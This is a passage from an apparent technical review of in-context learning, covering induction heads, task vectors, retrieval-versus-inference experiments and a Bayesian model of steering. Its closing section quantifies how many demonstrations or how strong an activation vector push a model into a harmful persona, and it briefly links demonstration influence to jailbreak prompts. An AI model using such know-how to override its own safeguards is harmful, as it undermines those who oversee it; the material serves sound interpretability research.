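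Yang and colleagues then removed the top 3% of each kind of head. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were labels from the prompt fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy also fell sharply. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30%, but the share of answers that were labels from the prompt fell by only about 10%. The models still answered with one of the labels but often chose the wrong one. The recognition heads attended to the labels of the demonstrations, while the learning heads attended to the query.

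Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of altering the prompts. Scrambling the letters of the demonstration texts keeps the label set but destroys the link between texts and labels. With these prompts, removing the learning heads made almost no difference, while removing the recognition heads did as much harm as before. Replacing the natural labels with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1" had the opposite effect, and removing the recognition heads mattered little. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the two functions are independent. It also suggests that these recognition heads are tied to the meanings of the original labels, so other heads may do the same job in a prompt that uses "foo" and "bar".

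The most important result for the wider debate is that induction heads overlapped far more with the recognition heads than with the learning heads. The top 10% of induction heads ranked, on average, around the top 20% for recognition but only around the middle for learning, where a random set of heads would also rank. This fits the format of the prompt, because the same arrow comes before every label. A head that matches only the arrow makes "foo" and "bar" both more likely, so the choice between them depends on other heads.

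It is therefore a mistake to treat induction heads as evidence of retrieval and task vectors as evidence of inference. In these classification tasks, induction heads mainly supply the set of possible answers, which is part of identifying the task, and a task vector may supply little more. Vectors built from recognition heads restored few-shot accuracy in prompts without demonstrations, while vectors built from learning heads restored much less of it. A model that can already distinguish praise from complaint may need only the set of possible answers.

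That explanation doesn't cover every task vector. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often encode the vocabulary of the answers, but that this vocabulary alone wasn't enough to rebuild a working vector. In their own test of open-ended writing, Yang and colleagues asked for short film reviews of a given sentiment. Such reviews have no fixed set of labels to recognise, and vectors from the learning heads worked best.

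An induction circuit can even carry a function instead of a token. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models sums with every answer one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5". The circuit in Gemma-2 9B has the same layout as an induction head. Heads at each answer attend to the equals sign just before it, where the model has already computed the ordinary sum, and record the difference between that sum and the answer given. Later heads at the final equals sign attend to the earlier answers and carry forward the add-one function.

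With 16 demonstrations, the model got 86% of these sums right. Replacing the output of six of the later heads with their output on normal sums reduced its accuracy to 0%, and the model answered every sum in the ordinary way. Each head contributed a different part of the rule. For example, given an input of $x$, one head raised the score of $x+1$, another lowered the score of $x$, and a third raised the scores of all digits above $x$.

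### What one added vector cannot express

A task vector is the same for every query, which limits what it can do. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose that an inserted task vector acts like a single demonstration, formed as a weighted sum of the real ones. They derived this for transformers with linear attention, where one demonstration $(x_1,y_1)$ gives the model the rule $W=y_1x_1^\top$, up to a constant. This matrix has rank one, so it turns every input into a multiple of $y_1$.

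Such a rule can't swap two different vectors unless one is the negative of the other. If $Wx=y$ and $Wy=x$, then $x$ and $y$ are both multiples of $y_1$, so $x=cy$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ to both sides gives $y=cx=c^2y$, so $c$ is 1 or −1.

Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama-7B with ten demonstrations. With a task vector, the model scored 91% on turning lower-case letters into capitals and 99% on the reverse. When the task was to switch the case of whichever letter appeared, it scored 100% with demonstrations and 55% with a task vector. With the task vector, it usually gave the right letter but got the case right only about half the time. Copying and antonyms were exceptions, as the theory predicts if antonyms have roughly opposite vectors.

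The failure fits the theory, but Llama isn't a linear transformer, and other causes are possible. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that task vectors arising naturally in training are often weak and mixed with information about the query. A vector recorded after a lower-case query might therefore partly encode "answer with a capital". The study strengthened the vectors by adding a term to the training loss that rewards separating the task from the query.

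In October 2026, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, replaced the added vector with an operation that depends on the input. Let $u$ be an attention head's output in a prompt with demonstrations, and $u'$ its output when it can't attend to them. Then

$$u=w\,u'+b$$

Here $w$ is the share of attention the head gives to everything except the demonstrations, and $b$ is what it copies from the demonstrations. The equation follows from the definition of attention, so it holds exactly for any prompt and head.

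For example, suppose a head puts 60% of its attention on the demonstrations, so $w=0.4$, and consider one component of its output, with $b=1$. The demonstrations change $u'=5$ to 3 and $u'=10$ to 5. These changes are −2 and −5, so adding the same number in both cases can't reproduce them.

A task operator consists of the values of $w$ and $b$ for every head and layer, averaged over a set of sample queries and then applied to new queries without demonstrations. These are some of the accuracies for Qwen3-8B, in per cent:

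| Task | No demonstrations | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a word | 0 | 49 | 37 | 67 | 69 |
| Change to capitals | 0 | 95 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse a sequence | 0 | 9 | 21 | 60 | 67 |
| Remove duplicates | 0 | 9 | 57 | 66 | 77 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 59 | 74 | 64 | 79 | 91 |
| Competition maths (MATH500) | 19 | 26 | 22 | 51 | 61 |

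The operator works best on tasks where the answer depends on the details of the input, such as reversing a sequence. It also fails where demonstrations do, as on competition maths, where the two Llama models in the study gained little or nothing from demonstrations and the operator didn't help either.

Since the equation holds for every head, it can't by itself show whether the model inferred a task, and neither can Dherin and colleagues' rewriting of a prompt as a change of weights. The success of the averages is more informative. An averaged $b$ is the same for every query, so it can't hold the result of looking up the demonstrations closest to a particular query. On translation, the operator works nearly as well as eight demonstrations, so the model evidently doesn't need such a lookup there. Xiong and colleagues didn't test arbitrary labels, the case in which Gao and Gao found a lookup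 circuit.

In a further test on Qwen3-4B, versions with only $w$ or only $b$ scored zero on all the word and sequence tasks. A single function vector reached 95% on capitals in the same model, so these zeros don't show that simple tasks require both. Changing every layer by addition alone may disrupt the model more than adding one well-placed vector.

### How the number of training tasks selects a mechanism

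Gibson and colleagues' small transformers show when training produces an induction circuit and when it produces a task vector. They varied $K$, the number of Markov chains in the training data, and found four phases. The phases differ in what the network counts and in what it does with the counts:

| Phase | What the network counts | How it predicts the next state |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Single states | Uses their frequencies in the sequence |
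| M1 | Single states | Identifies a training chain and recalls its transition table |
| G2 | Pairs of neighbouring states | Uses what followed the current state earlier (induction) |
| M2 | Pairs of neighbouring states | Identifies a training chain and recalls its transition table |

In the sequence A B A B A, single-state counts make A slightly more likely than B as the next state, while pair counts favour B because B has followed A every time. Both M phases are better than their G counterparts on short sequences from the training chains, because picking one of 64 known chains takes less evidence than estimating a ten-by-ten transition table. The M phases fail on new chains.

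In phase M2, the first attention layer and feedforward block encode each pair of neighbouring states, the second attention layer averages these encodings, and the second feedforward block combines the average with the current state to predict the next one. The average is a task vector, and it passes the transplant test. When Gibson and colleagues moved it from a sequence generated by chain B into one generated by chain A, the network predicted according to chain B. The vector encodes each training chain's probability given the sequence more than it encodes the observed transitions, so it is close to a literal posterior over the training chains.

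Every network began in G1. What happened next depended on two thresholds in $K$:

- Below the first threshold, about 94 chains, the network moved to M1 and then gradually to M2, without ever forming an induction head.
- Between about 94 and 7,000 chains, it moved abruptly to G2 and handled new chains well. With enough further training it memorised the training chains and ended in M2, so it lost this ability.
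- Above about 7,000 chains, Gibson and colleagues expect it to stay in G2 however long training continues.

The first threshold arises because the induction circuit competes with memorisation. The induction circuit takes about the same time to form whatever the number of chains, while memorising takes longer as the number grows. Whichever circuit predicts well first has more influence on the output, so training improves it further and the other one stalls. Near 94 chains, some networks formed induction heads fairly quickly and others never did, although they differed only in their random starting weights.

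Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the speed of one process at a time. Slowing only the learning of the induction circuit roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorisation, by giving the second feedforward block the identity of the chain that had produced the sequence, raised it about tenfold. These interventions are strong evidence for a race between the two processes, because the first left the network's architecture unchanged.

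The second threshold comes from limited capacity. As $K$ approaches it, the time the network spends in G2 grows roughly as $1/(7000-K)^2$. Extrapolating this curve gives the threshold of 7,000, while an estimate based on the share of chains that networks memorised gives about 5,000. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, the main limits on capacity were the size of the task vector and the block that turns it into predictions. Removing one hidden layer from that block cut the threshold to a tenth, while adding a layer to the encoder hardly changed it.

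A task vector can work without recalling a memorised chain. The simplified circuit predicted new chains almost optimally without an induction head when its vector had about 100 numbers, enough for a full ten-by-ten table, and it was trained on very many chains. This bears on the objection that task inference can't handle a task with a prior of zero, because the same kind of circuit can either select a stored task or describe a new one, depending on its size and training data.

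### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the same kind of transition without referring to circuits. They trained transformers on drawing balls from urns, linear regression and classification, and compared each network with two ideal Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor has a prior limited to the tasks in the training data, while the generalising predictor's prior is the whole distribution those tasks came from.

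Suppose the training data contain two urns, one with 20% red balls and one with 80%, and a new urn yields 60 red balls in 100 draws. The memorising predictor assigns almost all probability to the 80% urn and gives the next ball an 80% chance of being red. The generalising predictor estimates the share of red balls from the draws and gives a chance of about 60%. Both apply Bayes' rule and differ only in their priors.

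Wurgaft and colleagues treat training itself as a choice between these predictors. After $N$ training steps on $K$ tasks, the log-odds in favour of memorising are

$$\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(K)-\Delta C(K)$$

$\Delta L$ is how much better the memorising predictor fits the training data. $\Delta C$ is how much more complex it is, estimated by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. A memorising predictor must store every task, so its complexity grows with $K$. The constants $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, and a third that sets how heavily complexity counts in $\Delta C$, come from fitting the formula to the networks' outputs.

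For example, with $\gamma=1$, $\alpha=0.5$, an advantage in fit of 0.1 and a complexity gap of 10, memorising becomes the more probable strategy when $0.1\sqrt N$ exceeds 10, which happens after 10,000 steps. If more tasks double the complexity gap and halve the advantage in fit, the switch comes only after 160,000 steps. A network can therefore generalise for a long time and then stop, because the simpler strategy has an early advantage but the effect of the memorising strategy's better fit grows with training.

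With just three constants fitted per problem, the formula closely predicted the networks' outputs, including in training conditions left out of the fit. On linear regression, it accounted for 97% of the variation on average. It also predicted that the time before the switch grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, and further experiments confirmed this.

The two explanations are mostly compatible. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks with wider feedforward blocks memorised more, which is consistent with the capacity limit that Gibson and colleagues found in those blocks. But a tradeoff between fit and complexity doesn't by itself predict that slowing the learning of one circuit will move the boundary, because slowing it changes neither the fit nor the complexity of the finished strategy. The race explains that result better. Wurgaft and colleagues also acknowledge that compressed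 length is only a rough guide to what is hard for a transformer to implement.

### How far the small networks reach

In seven models from the Pythia family, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. Their alternative explanation, that function-vector heads combine induction with something else, fits the evidence less well, because removing function-vector heads without strong induction scores also greatly harmed performance.

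The resemblance to the move from G2 to M2 is limited, however. In Gibson and colleagues' work, that move was a form of overfitting, and the networks lost the ability to handle new chains. The Pythia models kept their induction heads, and their few-shot accuracy continued to improve.

The form of the training data matters as well as the number of tasks. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on synthetic descriptions of 256 subjects, in which the filler words showed what kind of fact came next. The network learned the facts, but its accuracy was near zero when a prompt paired subjects with one kind of fact and left out the filler, as in "Niagara Falls, Canada; Colosseum, Italy; Parthenon". They then trained it further, using only half of the subjects, on prompts that required it to infer the kind of fact from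 examples. This fixed the failure for the other half too. At the same time, the network formed task vectors, which here are compact encodings of the kind of fact.

So a network can store facts without learning to use examples to select among them, if its training doesn't reward this. Web text contains tables, glossaries and lists that do reward it, so this result doesn't imply that language models need special fine-tuning to form task vectors.

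The thresholds of 94 and 7,000 are specific to one small architecture and to chains with ten states, and nobody can count the tasks in a pretraining corpus. A language model has more capacity than these networks, which should favour storing and recalling tasks, but its training data is also more varied, which should favour reading the pattern from the prompt. We can't tell from the toy results which effect is stronger for a given task, and Gibson and colleagues note that no one has yet traced a complete task-vector circuit in a large model.

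## Experiments that separate retrieval from task inference

On an ordinary prompt, looking up similar examples and inferring the task usually lead to the same answer. Researchers have therefore altered prompts in ways that should make the two accounts disagree:

| Change to the prompt | Similarity retrieval predicts | Task inference predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Labels are random | Accuracy falls to chance, because the votes carry no information | Accuracy survives if the texts and label names are enough to identify the task |
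| Labels are flipped | Answers follow the flip | Answers follow the flip once the evidence outweighs the prior for the usual meanings |
| Examples can't attend to one another | Little change, if each example is well encoded on its own | Little change if the evidence comes together at the query, a drop if the model builds up the task across examples |
| The query combines features never seen together | Answers split between the labels of the partial matches | Answers follow the feature that predicts the label |

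The last row separates retrieval from task inference most clearly, because in the other rows task inference allows more than one outcome, depending on the prior or on where the model combines its evidence.

### A new combination of colour and shape

Suppose a learner sees a green diamond called "dax", then a purple circle and a purple diamond, both called "fep". It must then name a green circle. Colour explains all three labels, but shape doesn't, because diamonds have had both names, so a learner that looks for a simple rule says "dax". A learner that compares the green circle with stored examples finds support for both names, because the circle shares its colour with a "dax" and its shape with a "fep". Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, adapted this test from research on how people learn categories. They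 call it partial exposure because the learner has seen circles but no green ones.

A learner might say "dax" only because it pays more attention to colour. The control for this is the same prompt without the purple diamond, where colour and shape explain the labels equally well. Suppose that under retrieval a match in colour adds 2 to an example's similarity score, a match in shape adds 1, and each example is weighted by $e^{\text{score}}$. The probability of "dax" in the control is then 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. The purple diamond shares neither feature with the green circle, so including it adds a weight of 1 for "fep" and lowers the probability of "dax" to about 0.67. Under task inference, the purple diamond rules out shape, so "dax" should become more likely. The two accounts therefore predict opposite changes, even if the learner prefers one feature.

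In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave small transformers two forms of the test. In the first, the labels stayed fixed throughout training, so the network had to store them in its weights, and it always followed the rule. In the second, the labels changed from one sequence to the next, so the network had to read them from its prompt, and it split its answers evenly between the labels of the two partial matches. The prompt also contained a third label, so random guessing would have spread the answers across all three.

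The training for the second form favoured neither strategy, because each query belonged to a class already shown in the prompt. When Chan and colleagues instead trained a network on sequences that required the rule, it followed the rule from context as well. Training can therefore change the default reliance on examples.

Pretrained language models fell in between. Chan and colleagues wrote the test in colour and shape words with nonsense labels and gave it to a model with 70 billion weights. The model favoured colour in the control, but when the examples made either feature predictive, it relied on that feature more often than it had in the control. A model with 7 billion weights did this less, and one with 1 billion behaved almost exactly like an exemplar learner. Adding layers or attention heads to the small synthetic networks had no such effect, so Chan and colleagues suggest that large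 models learn this behaviour from the rule-like structure of language.

This is good evidence that the largest model doesn't rely on retrieval with a fixed measure of similarity, though it comes from one family of 2022 models and one kind of task. It doesn't exclude retrieval with a measure that adapts to the prompt. A model that gave colour more weight because colour had predicted the labels so far would also pass the test, and its behaviour would be hard to distinguish from that of a model that had inferred the rule.

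### Keeping the examples apart

If a model looks up examples one by one, the examples shouldn't need to attend to each other. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, using prompts with hundreds of examples. They divided the examples into blocks and let each example attend only to its own block, the two blocks before it and the first block of the prompt. The query could still attend to everything. On Banking-77, where a model sorts bank customers' questions into 77 categories, the model kept 95% of its full-attention accuracy with blocks of 50 examples.

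Bertsch and colleagues conclude that long prompts help mainly because they contain more relevant examples to retrieve. Their results on Banking-77 also support this. With one demonstration, choosing the example that shared the most distinctive words with the query beat a random choice by 51.5 percentage points. With 1,500 demonstrations, the advantage was only 4.9 points, which would be expected if that many random examples already include close matches for most queries.

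But the examples were far from isolated. With blocks of 50, the last demonstration could still see 199 others, and blocks of fewer than 10 brought accuracy close to zero. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention*, varied what each block of 50 could see on the same task with a 7-billion Llama 2 model:

| What each block can attend to | Accuracy on Banking-77 |
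|---|---|
| Everything before it | 81% |
| The first block, the preceding blocks and itself | 80% |
| The first block and itself | 34% |
| Only itself | 2% |

The bottom rows are not clear evidence against retrieval. A query that can see hundreds of labelled examples should beat the roughly 1% accuracy of guessing among 77 labels, whether the model retrieves or infers the task. The collapse looks more like the model breaking down under an attention pattern absent from its training than like a loss of evidence.

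The top rows are compatible with task inference. When demonstrations are independent given the task, their log-odds add, and the model can do that addition at the query. The experiment shows that examples need some nearby context but not distant context, which is consistent with both accounts.

Grouping demonstrations by label can lower accuracy, which neither account predicts in its simple form. A kernel average ignores order, and so does Bayesian inference that treats the demonstrations as exchangeable. When Bertsch and colleagues sorted 1,169 demonstrations of one task by label, accuracy fell by 25.7 points. They suggest that the model encodes an example better when examples with different labels are nearby.

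### Tasks that need similar examples and tasks that don't

Removing examples is a more direct test than hiding them from each other. In November 2024, Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, removed either the 10% of demonstrations most similar to the query or the 10% least similar. They did this at seven prompt lengths $l$ from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens and averaged the ratio of the two scores:

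$$\text{ratio}=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{l}\frac{\text{score without the least similar}}{\text{score without the most similar}}$$

If a model scores 80% without the least similar examples and 64% without the most similar, the ratio at that length is 1.25. A ratio of 1 means that removing the most similar examples hurts accuracy no more than removing the least similar.

Across six models, classification tasks such as Banking-77 had clearly higher ratios than other tasks. The only reasoning task with a high ratio was naming a shape from its drawing commands, which is close to classification. Ratios were near 1 for mathematics, summarisation, science questions with worked explanations and most of the logic puzzles.

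Removing the closest matches could also hurt performance by removing the only examples with the right label. Zou and colleagues therefore replaced the most similar examples with the least similar ones that had the same labels, and the contrast between task types remained. It also remained when they measured similarity with sentence embeddings, which can match texts that share no words.

This is the best behavioural evidence for retrieval in classification with many labels. Task inference can still explain some of it, because a model that has to work out what each of 77 labels covers learns most about the boundary between labels from the examples near it.

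The evidence from the other group of tasks is weaker. Zou and colleagues describe these as tasks where the model must learn from all the demonstrations, but a ratio near 1 shows only that the model doesn't depend on the similar ones. The ratio would also be near 1 if the demonstrations hardly mattered, and on several of the reasoning tasks, adding more of them didn't consistently improve performance.

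### Random labels

In 2022, Min and colleagues replaced the labels in demonstrations with random ones and found that accuracy barely fell. If a model predicted by taking a vote among the labels of similar demonstrations, random labels would reduce its accuracy to chance, so retrieval alone can't explain this result. It became a standard argument that demonstrations mainly help a model identify which previously learned task to perform.

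Strict Bayesian inference can't explain it either. If 16 film reviews are labelled at random and 8 of the labels are correct, those labels are nearly 600,000 times more probable under random labelling than under an ordinary sentiment task with a 5% error rate. An ideal reasoner would conclude that the labels mean nothing and guess. The models must have relied on the texts and the label names and given little weight to how they were paired.

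Later studies by Yoo and colleagues (2022) and Kossen and colleagues (2023) found conditions in which the pairing of inputs and labels does matter. Pan and colleagues (2023) distinguished task recognition from task learning, which is the only one of the two that needs the pairing. They suggested that in large models, task learning keeps improving with more demonstrations. This distinction explains how the earlier and later results can both be right. Different attention heads serve the two functions.

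*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reproduced the random-label result and then gave all the demonstrations the same label. Six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters had to decide whether a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" meant a dog or a cat. When all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat", no model got more than 12% of the dogs right, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B recognised 42% of the dogs when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but none when all eight were.

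Both accounts predict this collapse. A vote in which every label is "cat" can only return "cat", and Liu accepts that a model that infers tasks could infer one whose answer is always "cat". Liu sees stronger evidence for retrieval in prompts with varied nonsense labels, drawn from five words such as "foo" and "vex". Four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that a Bayesian would treat such labels as uninformative. The labels carry no information about dogs and cats, but they are strong evidence that answers in this prompt are nonsense words, so task inference also predicts a low probability for "dog".

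The models still encoded the knowledge they needed. In Llama-3.2-1B, the activations a little past the middle of the network favoured the right animal almost every time, even when every label was wrong, but the upper layers then overrode that answer.

### Flipped labels

Flipped labels contradict the usual meanings of the words, for example by calling every favourable review "negative". Wei and colleagues reported in 2023 that large models followed the flipped labels, while small ones mostly kept to the usual meanings. Simple retrieval predicts that a model of any size will copy the flipped labels. Task inference explains small models' resistance through the prior, but the prior doesn't explain why larger models resist less, since they have if anything learned the usual meanings better, so something else must change with size. In the circuit that Gao and Gao traced, the brake heads' suppression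 of word meaning rose along with the margin in favour of the flipped labels, in models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights.

Newer results make the boundary between small and large models less sharp. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights and concluded that models of this size can't flip their labels, which is too strong. With eight flipped demonstrations, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B followed the flip on 52.6% of film-review sentences, whereas with correct labels it got 92.5% right, so the demonstrations had moved it about halfway. The claim that models never override word meaning rests on a measure that counts only answers matching both the true label and the flipped one. No answer can match both when there are only two labels, so the measure is zero for any model.

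*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with just over a billion weights learned flipped labels on some tasks. The models included Mamba models, which have no attention heads.

The stage of training also matters. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested saved checkpoints of the open OLMo3 models on prompts containing 24 to 100 demonstrations with flipped labels. On long film reviews, the small models kept to the labels' usual meanings throughout, while the large ones often followed the flipped meanings. But the models also switched back and forth between these two behaviors from checkpoint to checkpoint, even though their scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady.

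The swings were largest on a test where the answers to the example problems counted upwards (8 − 7, 1 + 1, 192 − 189) and the next problem, 68 − 60, broke the pattern. The correct answer is 8, but a model that continues the count outputs 4. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

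Wen and colleagues call the count shallow pattern-matching, but "the answers go up by one" is also a rule that fits every demonstration. The switch between 4 and 8 could therefore be between two inferred tasks. Either way, the result weakens comparisons that use one finished model of each size, because part of the difference between sizes might depend on when training stopped.

### Inferring a rule when the labels can't help

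Label words and familiar categories complicate all these tests, and several 2026 studies try to remove them. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, used two tasks that models can't do above chance without demonstrations: working out which arithmetic operation a prompt uses, and translating invented words. They corrupted one demonstration, for example by multiplying where the others added. Accuracy in four models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights fell by 16 points on average and by up to 58. It fell even when the other seven demonstrations were correct.

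On the arithmetic task, the corrupted operation accounted for 81% of the new errors in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B. These models had inferred a rule from a single example and applied it to new numbers, which they couldn't have done by copying an answer from the prompt. But a single example can have far more influence than Bayesian updating would give it. If each demonstration has a 5% chance of being wrong, seven demonstrations of one rule against one of another favour the majority rule by 19^6, or about 47 million, to one. The effect also depended on where the bad example appeared in the prompt. The influence of a single example matters for jailbreak prompts that mix compliance with refusals.

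In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Llama3-8B sort pairs of whole numbers below 100 into two classes, "Baz" and "Rud", divided by a straight line through the grid of pairs. Prompting the model with examples and fine-tuning it on the same examples gave similar accuracy. A map of the model's answers to all 10,000 pairs showed how it reached them.

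With few demonstrations, the prompted model extended labels along rows and columns, as retrieval predicts, giving a new pair the label of an example that shared one of its numbers. The model also pulled the boundary towards the diagonal, as if the task were to say which number is larger. No example suggested that rule, so it must have come from pretraining, as a prior would. The pull was weaker with fine-tuning.

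When the labels strictly alternated, the model gave every query the next label in the alternation, regardless of the numbers. It did so even for pairs that the prompt had given the other label, so it followed an inferred pattern rather than an exact match. Confavreux and colleagues favour task inference with priors from pretraining, but their results on rows and columns suggest that the same model also uses similarity.

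Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, used labels even further removed from familiar categories. They took a model's own activations for a set of sentences, drew a dividing line through them, and labelled each sentence by its side of the line. Eight models with 1 to 27 billion weights learned the labels from demonstrations when the line split the sentences along a direction in which the activations varied a lot. They learned much less when the activations varied little in that direction, even with hundreds of examples.

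Of six simple learning rules, the one that best predicted the models' answers compared each query with the average of each class. It did better than rules that compare the query with every stored example or only the nearest one. A class average is a summary that doesn't depend on the query, which sounds like task inference. But if similarity is a dot product and the examples vote with their raw scores, then

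$$\sum_{i\in\text{class}} q\cdot x_i \;=\; q\cdot\sum_{i\in\text{class}} x_i$$

The left side compares the query with every example, and the right side compares it once with their sum. When the classes are the same size, this is the same as comparing the query with each class's average. The better fit therefore counts against retrieval that relies on a few close matches, but not against retrieval in which every example votes.

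### Which account fits which tasks and models

Retrieval best describes in-context learning on tasks with many labels and arbitrary boundaries between them, such as sorting bank queries. The rule for such a task is little more than a list of cases, so there is not much to gain from inferring it. Retrieval also describes the 1-billion-parameter model in the partial exposure test and small transformers whose training never rewarded using rules.

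Task inference explains results best when the right answer appears nowhere in the prompt. In another test by Wen and colleagues, the prompt gave about 90 unremarkable facts about a historical figure but left out the name. From 2 trillion training tokens onwards, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 correctly named one such figure about 90% of the time, and it could not have retrieved the name from the demonstrations. Its answers to follow-up questions about the same person were less reliable, with accuracy ranging from 20% to 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. The shift towards rules in larger models also supports task inference, although Chan and colleagues' evidence for that shift covers only three model sizes.

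Binary classification with familiar labels is the most common test, but it is the worst at separating retrieval from task inference, because a good similarity measure and an inferred rule lead to the same label. Prompts meant to change a model's character are a better test, because the answers that matter usually don't appear in any demonstration.

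## Steering with examples and with activation vectors

If in-context learning works by similarity retrieval, an operator steers a model by choosing which demonstrations to include for each query and where to put them. If it works by task inference, the operator can adjust the odds of a task or character before any demonstrations are given, and how strongly the whole prompt favours it. One fixed prompt could then serve every query, and anything else that shifts the odds, such as an instruction or an activation vector, could replace some of the demonstrations.

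### When similar demonstrations help

Choosing demonstrations by similarity helps most in classification with short prompts, as the Banking-77 results showed. Bertsch and colleagues found that random demonstrations sometimes did better than similar ones when the model had to write an answer instead of choosing a label. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) reports no significant gain from elaborate selection methods over random choice on 18 datasets. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes combining a few similar demonstrations for each query with a large, fixed random set, whose computation the model can reuse across queries.

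Similar demonstrations can hurt performance on reasoning tasks. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five models worked solutions to the training questions most similar to the query, or to the least similar ones. The similar set did better on Banking-77, but on geometry, number theory and detective stories it did worse than the dissimilar set or an unselected one. They explain that two problems can read alike but need different methods, so the worked solution to one is misleading for the other. This counts against matching by topic or wording, but not against retrieval in general, because a model could match problems by the method they need.

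In *Similar Is Not Useful*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separate similarity from usefulness more directly, using a robot-control model. They ran the robot with many random sets of five demonstrations and estimated from its successes how much each demonstration helped. On new starting positions across 19 tasks, the robot succeeded 66.4% of the time with the five most useful demonstrations, 55.7% with the five that looked most like the current scene, and 55.5% with five random ones. Choosing by similarity could identify the right task when the scenes differed, but it didn't identify the useful demonstrations within a task.

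Measuring usefulness this way took 600 runs per task. Having a second model judge usefulness takes less compute. Song, Li and Xu (2026), in *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, took the 20 candidates most similar to each query and kept the eight that a judging model rated most useful. This raised the average accuracy of two small language models on five classification datasets by 3.3 to 6.3 percentage points, compared with using the eight most similar candidates.

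Even correct demonstrations can lower accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) started with 32 labelled film reviews and rewrote some of them. For example, they changed "I can say" to "I can't say" in a favourable sentence and changed its label to "negative". Every label was still right, but accuracy on ordinary reviews fell, in some cases below the level without demonstrations. They suggest that the negations lead the model to expect reversals, which is a task inference explanation. Retrieval also explains the result, because a favourable query now closely resembles sentences labelled "negative".

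The position of demonstrations in the prompt also matters, which neither account covers in its simple form. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) moved the same block of five demonstrations to different places in the prompt. On a news-sorting task, this changed up to 45.5% of the answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The best place was usually the start of the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, but it varied with the model and the task. Larger models were generally less sensitive to position.

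### One equation for demonstrations and vectors

The belief-dynamics model of Bigelow and colleagues combines the two things that an operator can adjust under task inference. It compares a target concept $c$, such as a psychopathic persona, with its complement $c'$, which covers all other behaviour. For a prompt $x$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=\log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}+\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

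The first term on the right is the prior log-odds, $b$, which is negative for a persona that the model rarely adopts unprompted. The second term is the evidence from the demonstrations.

If $N$ demonstrations all fit the persona and all count equally, the evidence grows in proportion to $N$. Real models gain less from each further demonstration, so Bigelow and colleagues assume that the $n$th one adds $A\,n^{-\alpha}$, where $A$ sets the scale and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the gains shrink. The total is then approximately

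$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}A\,n^{-\alpha}\;\approx\;\frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

with $\gamma$ as the strength of the evidence.

The steering vector $d$ is the difference between two averages: the model's activations on answers that fit the persona, and its activations on answers that don't. Bigelow and colleagues assume the linear representation hypothesis, on which each concept has its own direction in activation space, nearly perpendicular to the others. The log-odds are then $d\cdot v$ plus a constant, where $v$ is the current activation. Adding the vector with strength $m$ gives

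$$d\cdot(v+m\,d)=d\cdot v+m\lVert d\rVert^2$$

The log-odds rise by $a\cdot m$, with $a=\lVert d\rVert^2$, whatever the prompt has put into $v$. Because the shift is the same for every prompt, Bigelow and colleagues treat steering as a change in the prior. The full model is

$$\text{log-odds}=a\cdot m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

In practice they estimate $a$ from the model's answers, along with $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, because a real steering vector only approximates the concept's direction.

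The persona becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero, which happens at

$$N^*=\left(-\frac{a\cdot m+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

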